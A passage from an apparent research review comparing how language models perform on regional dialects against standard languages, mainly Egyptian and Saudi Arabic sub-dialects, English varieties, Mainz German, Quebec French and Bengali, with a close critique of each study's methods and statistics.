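The four models' accuracy scores were within about three points of each other, but their dialect scores differed by as much as 62 points. Most of EuroLLM's dialect errors (59 of 69) were major ones, typically a sentence entirely or largely in MSA. Errors of meaning were often small. In one translation, "around" in "around here" became *ḥawālī*, which means "around" only in the sense of "approximately".

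Reading the translations also showed that where the English left gender open, Command-R often chose feminine forms, while the other models and the MADAR translators used masculine ones. Automatic scores would penalise this unfairly, because a correct feminine translation loses points for not matching the MADAR translation.

When translating from Arabic into English, models scored higher and the differences between them were smaller. Most of the models that write poor dialect produced good English, which suggests that they understood the dialect. If they hadn't, they should have fallen just as far behind in this direction. The higher scores alone are weak evidence that models read dialect better than they write it, because English has fixed spelling and simpler word forms, which make a match with the reference translation more likely.

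## Differences between cities and regions within one country

The tests described so far treat Egyptian Arabic as one dialect. But Eida, Dolan and colleagues point out in *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) that "Egyptian" in language technology has come to mean the speech of educated people in Cairo and nearby cities. That is one of five groups of Egyptian sub-dialects. The second most widely spoken is Sa'idi, the Arabic of Upper Egypt in the south, which many Egyptians associate with rural life and poor schooling. Similarly, Al Kautsar and colleagues note that "Saudi" covers Najdi in the centre of the country, Hijazi in the west and Gulf-like speech in the east.

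A model's score in "Egyptian" may therefore be a poor guide to how well it works for someone from Upper Egypt. There is little evidence on this, and the only controlled comparison here is by Eida and colleagues.

### Sa'idi and Cairene forms in the same sentence

Eida and colleagues first tested which forms models find more probable. They took sentences from a collection of Sa'idi text, replaced a Sa'idi feature with its Cairene counterpart, and then replaced it again with a made-up form of similar length. This gave 134 comparisons, most of which differed in a single feature:

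| Kind of feature | Meaning | Cairene | Sa'idi | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | I | انا (*ana*) | اني (*ani*) | لديسلب |
| Word-building | I'll tell you | هقولك (*haʾullak*) | عقولك (*ʿagullak*) | دقولك |
| Spelling | you said | قلت (*ult*) | جلت (*gult*) | سلت |
| Vocabulary | well | كويسة (*kwayyisa*) | مليحة (*malīḥa*) | ازيلفغ |

Each version's score was its average log probability per token. This is the pre-training loss with the sign reversed, so a higher score means the model assigns the text a higher probability.

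Four of the five models gave the Cairene version the highest score about 80% of the time. They were the Arabic-centred Jasmine 350M, Jais-1 13B and Jais-2 8B, and Nile-Chat 4B, which had extra pre-training on Egyptian text. Llama 3.1 8B ranked the Cairene version first only about 50% of the time. But it ranked the nonsense version first in 11% of cases, compared with about 2% for the others, so it may simply be weaker in Egyptian Arabic.

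When the models ranked Cairene first, they ranked Sa'idi above nonsense in about 90% of cases. Eida and colleagues conclude that the models treat Sa'idi as legitimate Arabic but prefer Cairene, even in a sentence that is otherwise Sa'idi.

However, a model could prefer *malīḥa* to a nonsense word without having learned any Sa'idi, because *malīḥa* and similar words are common in other Arabic dialects. A stronger control would use a real form from a distant dialect, such as the Moroccan future marker. Some of the Cairene forms, including *ana* and the spelling قلت, are also the normal forms in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), so in those pairs a preference for Cairene can't be distinguished from a preference for MSA.

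### Why Aswan ranked above Cairo

Eida and colleagues also ran the models on MADAR sentences from Cairo, Alexandria and Aswan, together with the MSA versions, and counted how often each version got the highest score. MSA came first most often in every model except Nile-Chat. Among the cities, Aswan came first most often, followed by Alexandria and then Cairo. This is surprising because Aswan is in Upper Egypt.

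The counting method may be part of the reason. Since MSA usually won, a city could come first only in the remaining sentences, probably those where its translation is closest to MSA. Cities with similar translations also divide the first places between them. For example, if the Cairo and Alexandria versions both beat Aswan's in 60% of the remaining sentences, and each comes first in half of those, Aswan leads with 40% against 30% each, although it loses to both of them more often than it wins.

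The Aswan translations may also contain few Sa'idi features. In the sentence about the small room, the Aswan translator used *khāliṣ* for "very", as Cairenes also do. Eida and colleagues list the word as a Cairene form, though in the sense "at all". One sentence is weak evidence, but a translator from Aswan could easily avoid forms that other Egyptians look down on.

Genuine Sa'idi can also be closer to MSA than Cairene is. For example, "how" is *kīf* in Sa'idi, spelled like MSA *kayf*, but *izzāy* in Cairene. Translators' spelling habits also affect the score, even where the dialect doesn't differ. The Alexandria translator, for instance, wrote the final letter of *di* ("this") without its dots.

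Familiarity with MADAR is a less likely reason, because the collection has an extra 10,000 sentences for Cairo but not for Aswan. Measuring how many words each city's sentences share with MSA, then comparing the two cities directly, would help decide between the other explanations. Until then, the result is a reason not to treat every text from Upper Egypt as a test of Sa'idi.

### Sa'idi features in exam questions

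A model may assign a form low probability and still interpret it correctly, so Eida and colleagues adapted a method that Pan and colleagues had used for English. They searched three exams: ArabicMMLU, which is written in MSA, and the Egyptian parts of AraDiCE and DIALECTALARABICMMLU. They looked for 24 features, such as the future marker and the words for "in" and "how", and used a program to write Cairene, Sa'idi and nonsense versions of each question.

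The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, compared with the Cairene version:

| Exam | Model | One feature, Sa'idi | One feature, nonsense | Two or more, Sa'idi | Two or more, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArabicMMLU | Jais-2 8B | −1.1 | −3.0 | −3.3 | −8.6 |
| ArabicMMLU | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.0 | −3.9 |
| ArabicMMLU | Nile-Chat 4B | −0.6 | −1.5 | −1.9 | −5.6 |
| AraDiCE | Jais-2 8B | −1.4 | −4.1 | −3.9 | −8.6 |
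| AraDiCE | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| AraDiCE | Nile-Chat 4B | −0.5 | −2.3 | −3.6 | −5.6 |
| DIALECTALARABICMMLU | Jais-2 8B | +0.1 | −1.3 | −1.5 | −4.9 |
| DIALECTALARABICMMLU | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.4 | −0.7 |
| DIALECTALARABICMMLU | Nile-Chat 4B | −1.7 | −1.7 | −2.7 | −6.8 |

Sa'idi lowered accuracy in 17 of the 18 comparisons, but often by less than two points. Jais-2 had the most consistent losses, which were statistically significant on ArabicMMLU and AraDiCE, and on DIALECTALARABICMMLU when a question contained three or more Sa'idi features. The results for Llama and Nile-Chat were significant only in some conditions, and sometimes were no longer significant when more features changed, perhaps because fewer questions were left.

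In most conditions, Jais-2 lost between a third and a half as many points with Sa'idi forms as with the meaningless words in the nonsense columns. Llama lost less than a point on the two Egyptian exams even with the meaningless words. It could evidently answer without those words, so these exams can hardly show whether it understands the Sa'idi forms.

Most of the changes were also tiny. In 87% of the ArabicMMLU items, the program only shortened "in" (في to ف) or "on" (على to ع), or changed the word for "which". Many Cairenes also shorten "in" and "on" in casual writing. These two words have the same form in Cairene and MSA, so in the 72% of items where they account for the changes, the "Cairene" version is identical to the original question. Those items compare edited text with unedited text, and some of the loss might occur with any unusual spelling. An extra control with harmless misspellings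 would have helped test this.

Questions written fully in Sa'idi would also differ from Cairene ones in vocabulary and spelling, so they might cause larger losses. But the test included none of the leading commercial models, which may perform much better.

### How much of the effect is noise

Eida and colleagues also report conditional losses, which look much larger. When questions contained a single Sa'idi feature, Nile-Chat got wrong up to 35% of those it had answered correctly in Cairene. But it also got wrong in Cairene up to 32% of those it had answered correctly with the Sa'idi feature. On ArabicMMLU, it got wrong in MSA 27.5% of the questions it had answered correctly in Cairene, although most of those questions were identical in the two versions. Its answers must therefore have varied at random between runs, and very little of the conditional loss can be due to Sa'idi.

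Llama's reported conditional loss on ArabicMMLU, 1.6% (68 of its 4,224 correct answers), is probably a misprint. Its overall accuracy fell by 0.77 points on 9,689 items, a net loss of about 75 correct answers, so it must have lost at least that many. Judging by the other figures, the conditional loss should be about 7%. Eida and colleagues' conclusion that Llama was the least affected model rests partly on the 1.6% figure.

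The number of items also overstates the amount of evidence. DIALECTALARABICMMLU has 3,135 Egyptian questions, but the single-feature test has 6,739 items because a question with several features appears once for each feature. McNemar's test treats these repeats as independent items.

Jais-2's loss between Cairene and Sa'idi on ArabicMMLU would remain statistically significant even if half of the items were repeats. The model answered about 363 items correctly only in Cairene and 255 only in Sa'idi, which gives a McNemar value of 18.9. With half of the items as repeats, the value would still be about 9, well above the threshold of 3.84. A small loss is therefore well supported, whether Sa'idi grammar or unfamiliar spelling caused it.

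Llama and Nile-Chat lost more accuracy between MSA and Cairene than between Cairene and Sa'idi. When two or more features changed in ArabicMMLU, Llama scored 45.5% in MSA, 38.7% in Cairene and 36.7% in Sa'idi. Nile-Chat lost 2.6 points between MSA and Cairene and another 1.9 between Cairene and Sa'idi. Jais-2 lost only 1.6 points between MSA and Cairene, but 3.3 between Cairene and Sa'idi.

### The regions of Saudi Arabia

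In *From Words to Proverbs*, Al-Monef, Alhuzali and colleagues (2025) introduce Absher, a test of Saudi words, phrases and proverbs. They collected 3,094 expressions from an online dialect dictionary and had GPT-4o write six questions about each. Native speakers checked a sample of 600 questions and agreed with 93% of the answers marked correct.

| Region | Questions | Expressions |
|---|---|---|
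| Central | 5,652 | 942 |
| Western | 5,262 | 877 |
| Southern | 2,682 | 447 |
| Northern | 414 | 69 |
| Eastern | 216 | 36 |
| Used across the country | 4,338 | 723 |

Six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters had average scores between 38.9% and 50.4%. Al-Monef and colleagues conclude that all six struggled particularly with southern and eastern expressions, but they give no accuracy figures by region and base their regional analysis on single example questions. All six models got the southern example wrong, a proverb with a missing word ("Plan in water and pinch in a rock", in their translation), but this would happen 18% of the time if the models guessed independently among four options.

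The examples also differ in question type. The northern one, which three models got right, was a true/false question, while the eastern one asked about the use of a word in context. Comparing them therefore cannot separate the effect of region from that of question type.

Al-Monef and colleagues also report that the models were good at naming the region an expression comes from, but their own figures cast doubt on this. For single words, Mistral 7B had 69.8% accuracy, 25.0% average recall and 17.4% average precision. A model that gave the same letter every time would produce exactly this pattern. It would find all the correct answers under that letter and none under the other three, so its average recall would be 25% and its average precision would be a quarter of its accuracy, or 17.4%. Jais 13B had almost the same pattern. The correct answer was probably under the same letter in about 70%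 of these questions, even though the researchers had tried to randomise the order.

Publishing the accuracy for each region would be an easy improvement, but the eastern result would remain uncertain. If its 216 questions were independent, the margin of error would be about 7 points either way, but because they come from only 36 expressions, it could be as large as 16 points.

### City labels in translation and dialect identification

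MADAR has translations for 25 cities, but it is hard to compare how well models translate into each one using the results from Jon and colleagues. They scored 32 separate test files but show the separate scores only in charts, and their tables combine the files for each country. The Egyptian file from which they took sentences for human rating is called "madar.test.nil.1.eg", which indicates a region and a country but no city.

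Matching the files to cities would not solve the main problem, because the researchers asked the models for "Egyptian Arabic", not for the Arabic of Aswan. A model that responded in perfect Cairene Arabic would score lower against the Aswan translation even though it had followed the prompt. Jon and colleagues point out that country names are imprecise labels for dialects. A fair test would name the city in the prompt and compare the results with those from a prompt that names only the country.

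*Jais 2* (2026), written by the developers of the Jais-2 models, presents an identification test based on the same 25 cities. The test replaces the city labels with broader dialect names, so models did not have to identify a city. Each sentence had five options, so guessing would score 20%. Jais-2 70B averaged 57.1% and correctly identified 87.4% of the Egyptian sentences.

The number of Egyptian sentences, 5,777, suggests that they came from all three Egyptian cities in MADAR. If Jais-2 had identified 95% of the sentences from Cairo and Alexandria but only 72% of those from Aswan, the combined score would have been almost the same. The training data was less balanced across cities. It included 9,953 Egyptian sentences from MADAR, close to the 10,000 additional sentences that MADAR has only for Cairo.

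The developers also trained the models in translation with about 10,000 MADAR sentences each for Egyptian, Levantine, Tunisian and Moroccan. This may help explain why Jais-2 did so well in Jon and colleagues' study, since it was trained on the same kind of travel phrases, probably in the dialects of Cairo, Beirut, Tunis and Rabat.

Some of the low identification scores may be due to wrong labels. Jais-2 70B identified only 23.7% of the Saudi sentences, which the developers list as "Saudi Arabic (Najdi)". MADAR's Saudi sentences come from Riyadh and Jeddah, and Jeddah speaks Hijazi, so the label is wrong for about half of them. Another group is coded as Iraqi Arabic, but the developers call it Iraqi in one table and Yemeni in others. Jais-2 scored 6.7% on it, far below chance, which suggests a wrong label more than a weak model.

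Salameh and colleagues' classifier could often identify the actual city. But many sentences are valid in more than one place, and forcing a single label hides this overlap between dialects. *Curriculum Learning and Pseudo-Labeling Improve the Generalization of Multi-Label Arabic Dialect Identification* (2026) reports an experiment with 200 sentences from Doha. A classifier that had to choose one label assigned 144 of them to Qatar. A model that could choose several countries assigned 199 to Qatar, all 200 to Saudi Arabia and 194 to Libya, averaging more than eleven countries per sentence. This model exaggerated the overlap, because although many Doha sentences are surely valid elsewhere in the Gulf, it is hard to believe that nearly all of them are valid in Libya.

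### What a city-level test needs

A city's effect on a model's scores is hardest to separate from the translator's. If one person from Aswan translates 2,000 sentences, the translations also reflect that person's spelling, education and willingness to write in Sa'idi, the dialect of Upper Egypt, and adding more sentences from the same person does not solve this. At least two people from each city should translate the same sentences independently. If a model's scores differ as much between two Cairo translators as between Cairo and Aswan, there is no good evidence of a city effect.

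The sentences must also have the same meaning in every city. Absher's expressions cover different subjects in each region, so a lower score for the south could simply mean that the southern list contains more obscure proverbs. Researchers could avoid this by testing the same everyday meanings in each region and testing proverbs separately.

The number of questions depends on how often a model's answers change. For small gaps, the 95% margin of error is approximately

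margin = 1.96 × √(share of answers that change / number of questions)

where the share counts answers that go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. For Jais-2 on ArabicMMLU, it was 6.4% between Cairene and Sa'idi, so a margin of one point would take about 2,500 independent questions. For Nile-Chat it was about 26%, which would take about 10,000. Switching off random variation in the answers is therefore much cheaper than writing more questions.

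Finally, researchers should report the gap separately for sentences that contain a local feature, and collect real messages from people in the city. Sa'idi speakers who write to a chatbot may use fewer Sa'idi forms than a translator would, or mix them with Cairene, and the gap they experience depends on what they write.

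## Comparing Arabic with English and other languages

Eida and colleagues took the method for their Sa'idi exam test from a study of English, so English is the best place to look for dialect gaps to compare with those in Arabic.

### English exam questions rewritten by rule

In that study, Pan and colleagues used the Multi-VALUE program to rewrite three tests in six varieties of English. BoolQ has yes/no questions that people typed into Google, SciQ has science exam questions, and MMLU has questions in 57 subjects. The program rewrote only the questions, not the answer options.

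The table shows how many points models lost compared with Standard American English. It covers all questions, including those the program did not change, so each pair of scores comes from the same questions. The figures are averages for Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini, but the MMLU column leaves out Gemma 2B because it was guessing much of the time.

| Variety | BoolQ | SciQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
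| Chicano English | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Appalachian English | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Southern English | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| African American English | 2.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Indian English | 3.2 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Singaporean English | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Average | 2.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

The varieties rank in nearly the same order on all three tests, with the largest losses in Singaporean English. Pan and colleagues point out that this variety grew out of contact between languages and has many constructions that American English lacks. The losses on SciQ are small, probably because the questions were easy. All three models scored above 94% on them in the standard variety.

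In Singaporean English, the loss above chance was about 14% on BoolQ and 7% on MMLU.

Pan and colleagues emphasise much larger figures, which are conditional losses. These measure how many of the questions a model answered correctly in the standard variety it then got wrong in the dialect. In African American and Singaporean English, which they single out, the losses ranged from 5.0% to 16.7% on BoolQ and from 7.7% to 21.6% on MMLU. Conditional losses leave out the answers a model gains, and GPT-4o mini, for example, lost about 930 right answers on MMLU in Singaporean English but gained about 610. Without knowing how many answers it would lose after a harmless rewording, nobody can tell how many of the 930 it lost because of the dialect.

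The researchers also applied the grammar rules one at a time. One rule replaces "there" with "it", which turns "How many kcal are there in one gram of ethanol?" into "How many kcal is it in one gram of ethanol?" GPT-4o mini answered the first version correctly and the second incorrectly. This rule lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on the questions it could change. Replacing "you" with "y'all" lowered it by 1.3 points, and dropping "is" or "are" before a noun lowered it by 1.0. Leaving out "the" rarely lowered accuracy.

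These three rules can explain most of the loss in several dialects, as Pan and colleagues conclude, but only on the questions to which a rule applies. Of the about 35,000 questions in the three tests, the rule for "there" applies to 1,629 and the rule for "y'all" to 1,377, so neither can account for much of a dialect's total loss. Some of the rewritten questions are also unnatural. The program produced "can y'all drive with a beer in texas", although "y'all" normally addresses several people and this question is about drivers in general.

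### Reasoning problems rewritten by speakers

People's rewrites sound more natural than a program's. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) had 13 speakers of African American English rewrite 1,216 problems in programming, mathematics, logic and planning for a test called ReDial. Other speakers checked that the rewrites sounded natural, and people who did not speak the dialect checked that no essential information was missing.

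Thirteen models solved an average of 59.7% of the problems in Standard English and 52.9% in African American English, a raw gap of 6.8 points. All of them did worse in the dialect, and the drop was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3 8B.

The size of the gap depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-4o lost 11.6 points when it received the problems alone, but only 4.3 when the prompt also told it to think step by step. Most of the 11.6-point gap came from the 240 planning problems, on which its score fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. It lost about three points on the other problems. Telling models to rephrase a problem in Standard English before answering generally improved their scores but did not close the gap.

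Lin and colleagues also rewrote the standard problems by rule, and even the versions with the most dialect grammar lowered scores less than the human rewrites did. This suggests that Pan and colleagues' study underestimates the losses from real dialect. Speakers changed whole phrases as well as grammar, for example replacing "encode the answer" with "wrap it up". But "wrap it up" is vaguer, so part of the extra loss may come from less precise instructions. To test this, researchers would need people to rewrite the same problems informally in Standard English.

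Yang later corrected errors in ReDial, turned it into a multiple-choice test of 1,200 problems and ran it on eight newer models. These are the scores with step-by-step reasoning:

| Model | Standard | African American English | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, larger model | 92.3% | 87.9% | 4.4 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | 3.4 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% | 1.5 points |
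| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.7% | 65.1% | 1.6 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.9% | 59.7% | 4.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 points |

Including the runs without step-by-step reasoning, the average gap was 3.4 points, half of what Lin and colleagues had found. Better models account for only part of this difference. Both tests included Llama 3.1 70B, and its gap without step-by-step reasoning fell from 6.4 points to 2.9 because of the planning problems. Yang required the answers in seconds, which made these problems much harder, and Llama's score on them in Standard English fell from 39.2% in the original test to 0.9%. Its score in dialect could therefore be at most 0.9 points lower.

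The gap persists in strong models too. GPT-5.5 made 8.9 errors per hundred problems in Standard English and 12.0 in African American English, about a third more.

Yang's study also includes a partial baseline. Nine smaller models lost 3.1 points on problems in African American English, but only 0.04 to 1.2 points when Yang translated the standard problems or added random typing errors to them. A second human rewrite in Standard English would be a better control, because typing errors don't change the wording or sentence structure.

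### Recognising national varieties of English

In *DialectLLM*, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell nine national varieties of English apart: American, Australian, British, Canadian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish. They had language models write conversations between a user and an assistant in American English, then convert them into the other varieties using rules that native speakers had checked. Unlike the Multi-VALUE rules, these also cover vocabulary and spelling. In the Irish version of one conversation, a "linen closet" becomes a "hot press".

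The best of the 17 models named the right variety about 70% of the time, but none reached 40% for Canadian English. Claude Opus 4.1 identified it correctly in 33% of conversations and labeled it American in 31%, while Qwen3 235B identified it correctly in 15% and labeled it American in 69%. Canadian spelling is mostly British but uses American forms such as "organize", so a conversation may contain few clues to the variety.

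Oh and colleagues accepted several labels when a conversation was valid in several varieties, which avoids the problem that Keleg and Magdy found in Arabic tests. As a side effect, small models did better on short conversations than on long ones, because short ones were often valid in British or American English and small models tended to choose those labels anyway. In the version with the most dialect grammar, every model with fewer than 8 billion parameters scored lower than a program that always answered "British" would.

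A second task was meant to measure how well models produce each variety. The models chose the most suitable reply from several candidates, and the best again got about 70% right. Because the models wrote nothing themselves, the task was another test of recognition.

The researchers also found that speakers of English dialects do not necessarily want an assistant to write as they do. Native speakers of six varieties compared replies that used the full grammar of a dialect speaker with replies that used only the features that suit an assistant. They preferred the limited version in 81% of cases and the full version in 4%. Robinson and colleagues, by contrast, counted an answer in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) as a failure when the user had written in dialect. Scores for writing dialect can therefore reflect different goals in the two languages.

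Oh and colleagues argue that failing to recognise a variety can lead to later mistakes. A shopping assistant that does not know a customer is British might order trousers when asked for "pants". Their argument is plausible for single words, but in the Arabic exam questions, models were worst at identifying Emirati and best at answering questions written in it.

Recognition is also easy to train, at least on this test. After training on similar conversations, Qwen3 8B improved from about 30% to about 90% on the shortest test conversations. It improved less on real texts from six countries, from 38.9% to 58.3%, so some of what it learned probably applied only to conversations made the same way.

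### Dialect words in German and idioms in French

The most extreme figures come from a study of the dialect of Mainz, a city in western Germany. In *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026) scanned a 1966 dictionary of the dialect and tested 12 open models on 1,851 of its words. In one task, the models had to define a dialect word, such as *Schimmes* ("hunger") or *Bitzelwasser* ("sparkling water"). In the other, they had to supply the word from its definition.

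| Task | Mainz words, average | Mainz words, best model | English words, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the word | 4.24% | 6.27% | 86.89% |
| Supply the word | 0.56% | 1.51% | 58.77% |

The difference of more than 80 points is not a dialect gap as defined here, because the comparison is with English words instead of Standard German ones. The two word lists also come from different dictionaries. Compilers of a dialect dictionary have good reason to collect words that outsiders do not know, and some of these are rare even in Mainz, where the dialect is losing speakers. Many Germans from elsewhere would presumably do badly too, but the study has no human scores. The models received each word without a sentence, and so without the context a reader would normally use.

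Spelling makes the second task even harder. An answer counted only if it matched the dictionary exactly, but the dialect has no fixed spelling, so a model that wrote the right word in a different spelling from the dictionary's would have scored zero. Bui and colleagues, for example, give two forms of the city's name, *Meenz* and *Määnz*.

None of this explains the low accuracy on definitions. Another language model judged whether each definition was right, and when the researchers checked 50 of the answers it had rejected, they agreed with every rejection. Showing Llama 3.3 70B the 50 words from a training set that were spelled most like the word in question, with their definitions, raised its accuracy only from 6.27% to 9.24%. The study is good evidence that open models know very little of the Mainz vocabulary, but it doesn't show how well they would answer an ordinary question from someone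 in Mainz, which would consist mostly of more familiar words.

Idioms test local vocabulary in a similar way. *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues, 2025) covers 4,633 expressions from Quebec and 4,938 from France. The models had to pick the right meaning of each expression from ten options. One Quebec expression is *attache ta tuque avec de la broche*, literally "fasten your woolly hat with wire", which means "brace yourself".

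Of 111 models, 73 did significantly better on the expressions from France, 10 did better on those from Quebec, and 28 showed no significant difference. With this many expressions, even a difference of about three points is statistically significant, so the 73 models include some with small gaps and some with large ones.

Beauchemin and colleagues argue that idioms suit this purpose because a model can work out much of a dialect's grammar from the standard language but cannot guess its idioms. However, the two collections may differ in difficulty. The expressions from France come from a book of the 1,001 favourite expressions of the French and the website Expressio, while those from Quebec come mainly from a dictionary of Quebec expressions. If one collection contains more obscure expressions, part of the difference in scores is unrelated to dialect. Surveying how many people in each place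 know each expression would make the comparison fairer.

About 40 models scored below the random baseline on at least one of two Quebec tests. Beauchemin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that training on French from France misleads the models. A simpler explanation is that many of these models could not follow the instruction to answer with only a number, counting from zero. Most of them also scored near the baseline on the expressions from France. Another 27 models, mostly commercial ones, got more than 80% right on both Quebec tests, though most of these still did slightly better on expressions from France.

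Models trained specially for French did no better on Quebec French. None of them was in the top group, and most were trained on French written in France or on machine translations of English.

### Bengali and Chinese varieties

Of these languages, Bengali is the most like Arabic in having regional dialects that differ greatly from a shared standard. In *Benchmarking Bengali Dialectal Bias*, Sami, Sumit and colleagues (2026) translated questions from standard Bengali into nine dialects and tested 19 models. They report severe performance losses, which were worse in dialects further from the standard. A language model graded the answers, and people decided cases where the judges disagreed.

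Speakers of standard Bengali only partly understand the dialect of Chittagong, in south-eastern Bangladesh, according to *5-Dialects-BN* (2026). The study found that the Rangpur dialect was closest to the standard in vocabulary, and models without special training did best on it.

Distance matters less when a model cannot write the dialects at all. *A Comparative Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques for Bengali Standard-to-Dialect Machine Translation* (2025) includes these BLEU scores for translation from standard Bengali into the dialects of Chittagong and Comilla, a city further north:

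| Model | Chittagong | Comilla |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.7 | 18.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 5.2 | 13.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.8 | 8.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1 | 3.4 |

The Gemma models' scores suggest that the Comilla and Chittagong dialects are equally difficult, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scores four times as high on Comilla as on Chittagong. The choice of model can therefore hide or reveal a difference between dialects, which is a separate problem from the doubts about BLEU.

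Cantonese, Wu and Hokkien are often called dialects of Chinese, but their speakers cannot understand Mandarin without learning it. *CantoNLU* (2025) tested BERT models, small predecessors of today's chatbots that analyse text but do not hold conversations, on seven Cantonese tasks. A model trained only on Mandarin averaged 68.1, and the best model with extra training on Cantonese averaged 69.4. One likely reason for the small difference is that words pronounced differently in Mandarin and Cantonese can be written with the same characters, whereas Arabic letters show many differences in pronunciation.

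Other Chinese varieties fare much worse. *SiniticMTError* (2025) reports that Qwen 2.5 Max and DeepSeek could reliably translate into Wu, which is spoken around Shanghai, but Llama and a specialised translation model could not produce usable text. The researchers knew of no general model that was reliable in Hokkien. They were choosing tools for a dataset rather than measuring a gap, but speakers are worse off when a model cannot write their variety at all than when it scores a few points lower.

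### Why the figures cannot be ranked

Side by side, the results seem to show that Mainz German has the largest gap and African American English one of the smallest:

| Variety | Result | Task | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainz German | 4.2% against 86.9% | Defining single words | Other words, in English |
| Quebec French | 73 of 111 models worse | Choosing the meaning of an idiom | Other idioms, from France |
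| Canadian English | Below 40% | Naming the variety | Other varieties |
| Singaporean English | 11.2% conditional loss, GPT-4o mini | Exam questions | The same questions in the standard |
| Moroccan Arabic | 6.9 points, average of 19 models | Exam questions | The same questions in the standard |
| African American English | 3.1 points, GPT-5.5 | Reasoning problems | The same problems in the standard |

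Only the last three rows contain dialect gaps, and they use different formulas. GPT-4o mini scored 71.5% on MMLU in Standard American English and 68.7% in Singaporean English, which is a raw gap of 2.8 points, a relative loss of 3.9%, a loss above chance of 6.0% and a conditional loss of 11.2%. Comparing the 11.2% with the raw gap of 6.9 points for Moroccan Arabic would make the Singaporean English gap look larger, when its raw gap is less than half the Moroccan one.

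The models also differ. Most of the 19 models in the Arabic study were weaker in MSA than GPT-5.5 is in English, and weaker models tend to lose a larger share of their ability in dialect. The dialect texts also vary in how far they depart from the standard. Multi-VALUE changes only grammar, while the Moroccan translators replaced so many words that their texts and the MSA versions share less than half of their combined vocabulary.

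### What a like-for-like comparison would hold fixed

To compare gaps in two languages, researchers would need four versions of the same test, one in each standard and one in each dialect. Several other things would have to match:

- Use new, unpublished questions that suit both cultures, and do not write them all in one of the languages.
- Have native speakers write both dialect versions under the same instructions. If a program writes one and people write the other, the methods alone could produce a difference.
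- Include a harmless rewording in each standard as a baseline.
- Give every version to the same models, with the same prompt and with random variation switched off.
- Choose questions on which a model scores about the same in both standards. Otherwise report the loss above chance beside the raw gap.

Whether to also hold the distance from the standard fixed depends on the purpose of the comparison. A study of whether models serve Moroccans worse than Singaporeans should compare the dialects as people use them, because a large distance from the standard is part of the Moroccans' problem. If the question is whether models handle variation worse in Arabic than in other languages, the dialect texts should be equally far from their standards.

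That distance is hard to compare across languages because Arabic attaches many small words to their neighbours. The Sa'idi word *ʿagullak*, for example, means "I will tell you", and changing only its future marker produces a different word. In English, the same change would affect one word out of four. Counting shared words therefore overstates how far Arabic dialects are from the standard, compared with English. Counting shared runs of characters, as chrF does, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

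### The nearest available pair

No published pair of studies meets all these conditions. The English feature-swapping study and its Egyptian adaptation come closest, because both used a program to change known features in exam questions and compared answers to the same questions.

Single dialect features lower accuracy by similar amounts in English and Arabic. Among the English rules that significantly lowered accuracy, the loss ranged from 0.3 to 3.1 points, with a median of about 1.1. On the exam originally written in MSA, replacing one Cairene feature with a Sa'idi one lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points.

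The losses look larger for Egyptian Arabic than for Singaporean English when several features change at once. Three features of Singaporean English together lowered scores by 2.0 points on the questions where all three could apply. Changing two or more features from MSA to Sa'idi lowered scores by between 4.5 and 8.8 points.

This doesn't establish a difference between the languages, for several reasons. The two studies tested different models. Eida and colleagues also put the answer options into dialect, while Pan and colleagues left them in the standard language. The English figures are averages over three tests, including the very easy SciQ, so they probably understate the loss on harder exams. The single-feature comparison in Egyptian Arabic is between two dialects, while the English one is between a dialect and the standard language.

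A new experiment could fix most of these problems with little work. Researchers could run both sets of questions on the same three or four multilingual models, keep everything else the same, and compare each dialect with its own standard. They could also add nonsense forms to the English test, as the Egyptian study did in its own, to check how many questions a model can answer without understanding the changed word.

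### Are the gaps larger in Arabic?

On exam questions, the average gap is 4.2 points for Arabic and 1.6 points for English converted into dialect by rules. But people translated the Arabic questions, changing the vocabulary as well as the grammar. When people rewrote English problems in dialect, the newer models lost 3.4 points, and Gemma 4 31B also lost 3.4 points across five Arabic dialects. The match may be a coincidence, because one test involves reasoning and the other mostly knowledge. Still, these results give no good reason to believe that switching from the standard language to a dialect lowers scores more in Arabic than in English.

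The evidence is better for comparisons between dialects of the same language. Model performance dropped most in Singaporean English and Moroccan Arabic, which are both far from the standard form of their language. The Bengali results suggest the same pattern, as do Kantharuban and colleagues' results for many other languages. Saudi Arabic did not fit the pattern among the smaller models, so distance from the standard cannot be the only influence.

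Arabic speakers are nevertheless likely to get worse answers overall, because models do worse in MSA than in English. In the Arabic exam study, scores fell more between English and MSA than between MSA and any of the dialects, although part of the first drop comes from using questions written in English. The dialect gap for Moroccans therefore starts from a lower score than the gap for speakers of African American English. If a developer improved only the Moroccan results until they matched those in MSA, the dialect gap would close, but Moroccans would still get more wrong answers than English speakers.

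## Does scarce training text explain the gap?

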